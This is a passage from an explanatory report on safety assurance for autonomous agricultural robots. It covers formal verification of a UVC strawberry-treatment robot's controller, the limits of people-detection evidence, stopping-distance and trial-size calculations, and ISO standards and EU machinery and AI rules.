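| Robustness certificate | Slight noise or haze will not make the detector lose a person it has found in a given image | The detector finds people in other images |
| Error-rate guarantee | The detector misses at most a stated share of people in scenes like the labelled ones | The new farm resembles the labelled scenes |
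| Perception contract | The robot stays in its row while its position error stays within a limit | The network keeps within that limit |
| Field tests | The whole machine stopped in the situations tested | The tests include the situations that matter |

The safety argument is easier to check if one small program makes the safety decisions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such a program for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The program intercepts each command from the operator or the navigation software, checks it against the current radiation hazard level, and either forwards or blocks it. Engineers can then trace each safety requirement to the part of the model that implements it.

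### A strawberry robot from hazard list to monitor

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, applied a complete workflow to an agricultural robot (RAS stands for robots and autonomous systems). The robot treats strawberry plants with UVC light, a form of ultraviolet that controls mildew but can injure human eyes. The workflow runs as follows:

1. Experts go through the robot's operating situations, list what could fail, and rate each failure by likelihood and severity. The critical case is a person who enters the danger zone unnoticed while the robot moves from one row to the next.
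2. The team models the robot, the person and the detector as linked state machines. A program then calculates how often the person ends up in the danger zone.
3. The team turns the results into safety requirements, each with a response and a deadline.
4. Engineers build a formal model of the safety controller, the software that sounds the alarm, slows or stops the robot, and switches off the lamp.
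5. A model checker compares every possible timed sequence of events in that model with the requirements.
6. The team builds the system, tests it indoors and outdoors, and installs it on the robot.
7. Software tools turn the requirements into monitoring programs, which watch for violations while the robot works and can halt it.

The required response depends on the person's distance and training. A companion study, *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025), sets the zone limits at 3 m and 7 m.

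| Person | Beyond 7 m | 3 to 7 m | Within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | alarm | alarm, slow down | lamp off, stop |
| Untrained | alarm, slow down | lamp off, stop | lamp off, stop |

The model checker took a few seconds to prove that the controller always completes the right response within two time units of a detection. It also proved that the controller never gets stuck and always responds to the same input in the same way. In a literature review that Adam and colleagues cite, only 8 per cent of the relevant papers combined checks before use with monitoring of the machine at work.

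### What the proof assumes about perception

The proof covers only what happens after the detector reports a person. If the detector never reports one, the controller has nothing to respond to, so it meets every requirement while the lamp stays on.

The proof also assumes that the content of each report is correct. If the detector mistakes a visitor 5 m away for a trained worker, the robot sounds the alarm and slows down but leaves the lamp on. The model assumes that at least one time unit passes between reports, so it does not cover two people reported at the same moment.

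The evidence for the detector, a YOLO network with a depth camera, comes from tests. In indoor tests it classified 94 per cent of images correctly, above the risk analysis's minimum of 70 per cent. Adam and colleagues give no figure for the outdoor tests. Accuracy on a set of images also differs from the probability of detecting a person 5 m away among plants, particularly at night, when growers run this treatment.

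The minimum comes from the companion study's risk model, which compares three detectors. One does not work, a normal one detects a person with a probability of 40 per cent beyond 7 m and 70 per cent between 3 and 7 m, and a high-performance one reaches 99 per cent in both zones. Compared with no detector, the normal one reduced the likelihood of injury by a factor of about ten, and the high-performance one by about a hundred. Adam and colleagues equate these reductions with safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the two lowest of four grades for how reliably a safety function works when needed. The 94 per cent from the indoor tests is below the high-performance detector's 99 per cent.

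These results help with design choices, but they depend on assumed detection rates and assumed probabilities that a person walks towards the robot. The model also makes a new random draw at each step, so a detector that misses a person once gets another chance, which it would not get in practice if a plant hid the person for several seconds.

### Stopping for a person partly hidden by crop

A requirement for this case might be that the machine stops at least 1 m away from a person if at least 30 per cent of their body is visible in its path. The 30 per cent threshold is a design choice. The international standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives a similar example of a face detector that typically needs more than 70 per cent of the face to be visible.

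The detection distance follows from the speed v, the delay t between image and braking, and the deceleration a:

distance = vt + v²/(2a) + margin.

At 2 m/s, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 1 m/s² on loose soil, the machine travels 1 m before braking and 2 m while braking. With the 1 m margin, it must detect the person from at least 4 m away. At 1 m/s, the required distance falls to 2 m.

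The strawberry robot needs more distance because its light can injure someone without contact. Under its hazard list, detecting a person at less than 3.6 m is a failure. If the robot moves at 1 m per second and a person walks towards it at 1.5 m per second, they cover the 0.6 m between that distance and the danger zone in 0.24 seconds.

*Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, points out that the public can generally enter the danger zones around these machines. KAN wants test dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothing, in postures including standing, kneeling and lying. It considers current assistance systems, which help a driver notice people, insufficient for driverless machines.

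| What the manufacturer must show | What methods can show today | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the required distance | Trials with dummies at measured distances, or an error-rate guarantee for similar scenes | Other farms and growth stages |
| Detection despite occlusion | Proofs that one more small patch will not remove a detection, and trials with measured crop cover | Many leaves at once |
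| Detection in dust | Proofs for uniform haze on small classifiers, and trials in real dust | Plumes of uneven density |
| Detection over repeated frames | Trials that count each approach to a person as one result | A proof for the sequence of images in an approach |

Trials can address all four points, but they require a lot of work. If the machine stops in time in all of 300 independent approaches, its failure rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. KAN's two body sizes and three postures make six cases. Three levels of crop cover, each in clear and dusty air, raise this to 36 cases, or 10,800 approaches at 300 per case. Pooling the cases would reduce the number of approaches, but a good average could then hide poor detection of a child lying in the crop.

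The images from one approach do not count as separate tests, because the same leaves may hide the person in all of them. An error-rate guarantee should therefore also count whole approaches rather than images, much as a guarantee for new farms counts farms.

No camera can detect a person completely hidden by the crop, so the safety case must limit the machine's speed instead. If a person could step out 1.5 m ahead and stand still, a machine with the same delay and braking would have to travel at 1.3 m per second or less to stop before reaching them.

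### Standards and European law

ISO 18497 is the main international standard for autonomous farm machines. The current part 1, on design principles and vocabulary, replaced the 2018 edition in July 2024 (ISO, 2024). Part 2 gives principles for obstacle protection systems, and part 4 covers verification and validation. The published scopes of these parts concern the machine and its protective systems and do not mention robustness certificates. Both strawberry-robot studies cite the 2018 edition, so a manufacturer who adopts their workflow should check it against the new parts.

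ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals directly with certificates. The BSI catalogue lists the August 2023 edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) as current. Developers who follow the standard describe the network's domain by measurable attributes with limits, state the property to prove, and apply a formal method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO/IEC also warns that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to others. The standard explains how to produce a certificate but does not require farm machine manufacturers to have one.

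In Europe, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date that recent changes to AI law have not moved, as the testing company Intertek confirms in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. It excludes tractors that have their own type-approval law, but includes machinery mounted on them. Its main demands on an autonomous mobile machine are these:

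- The machine works in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or it carries devices intended to detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both.
- Where relevant, a supervisor can receive information from the machine and stop it remotely, and the machine cannot operate while this function is inactive.
- If a component of a protective device fails, the moving parts stop or cannot start.
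- If sensor data control safety functions, the technical file describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer tested and validated it.

A robustness certificate could go into that file, but the regulation does not require one or set a minimum detection rate. For sprayers, it requires tests to check that the product lands on its target with little loss elsewhere. Melki and colleagues measured the share of weeds sprayed and the weed-free surface sprayed, and these measurements could support such tests.

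In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Until machinery has its own AI standards, compliance with standards adopted under the AI Act will count as compliance with the corresponding machinery requirements.

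A network that detects people so the machine can stop is a safety component under the amended AI Act, because its purpose is to prevent injury. A network that only decides where to spray probably is not, unless its failure could endanger people or property. The requirements that the Commission must carry over address poor robustness, among other risks, so they may increase demand for robustness evidence, but the amendment does not require certificates.

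Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises removing machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules, because AI performs a growing number of functions on which workers' lives depend. The detailed AI requirements may not arrive until August 2028, and until then the Machinery Regulation's general safety duties will apply.

### Formal proofs or simpler protection

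Supporters of formal methods argue that proofs provide evidence that testing cannot. According to ISO/IEC, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps performing as conditions vary, but proving it requires formal analysis. For the strawberry robot's controller, for example, the model checker covered every order and timing of detections in the model, including some that a field trial might never produce. Proofs can also find failures between tested values, as with the truck that a classifier mislabelled only in thin haze.

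The opposing view is that slower machines, separate sensors and a monitored stop reduce risk more directly. The European Union's machinery rules support this approach by requiring manufacturers first to remove hazards or minimise them through design, then to add protective measures, and finally to warn users about the remaining risk. In the braking example, halving the speed cuts the stopping distance from 3 m to 1 m, regardless of the network's output. The strawberry robot also has warning signals, bumpers and emergency stop buttons.

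These measures have limits too. A bumper reacts only on contact, which is too late for a lamp that can injure eyes from 3 m away. If two sensors each miss 10 per cent of people independently, 1 per cent of people go undetected by both. If the same leaves cause half of each sensor's misses, that figure rises to at least 5 per cent. A monitored stop needs a reliable signal, and the off-road alarm that Kang and Seo tested missed 40 per cent of dangerous events. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, concludes that monitors help with the gap between a model and the real world but cannot guarantee all behaviour in advance.

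Where crop may hide a person, simpler protection, such as a speed limit, has a stronger case than proof. Existing image proofs cover small changes to a scene, but the main uncertainty is whether the detector will register a half-hidden child at all. Proof is better suited to the controller, because the check takes seconds and covers the whole model. A manufacturer could therefore limit the machine's speed and formally verify the controller first, then spend most of the remaining budget on trials with dummies. Certificates for the detector would be most useful for choosing between networks that performed equally well in those trials.
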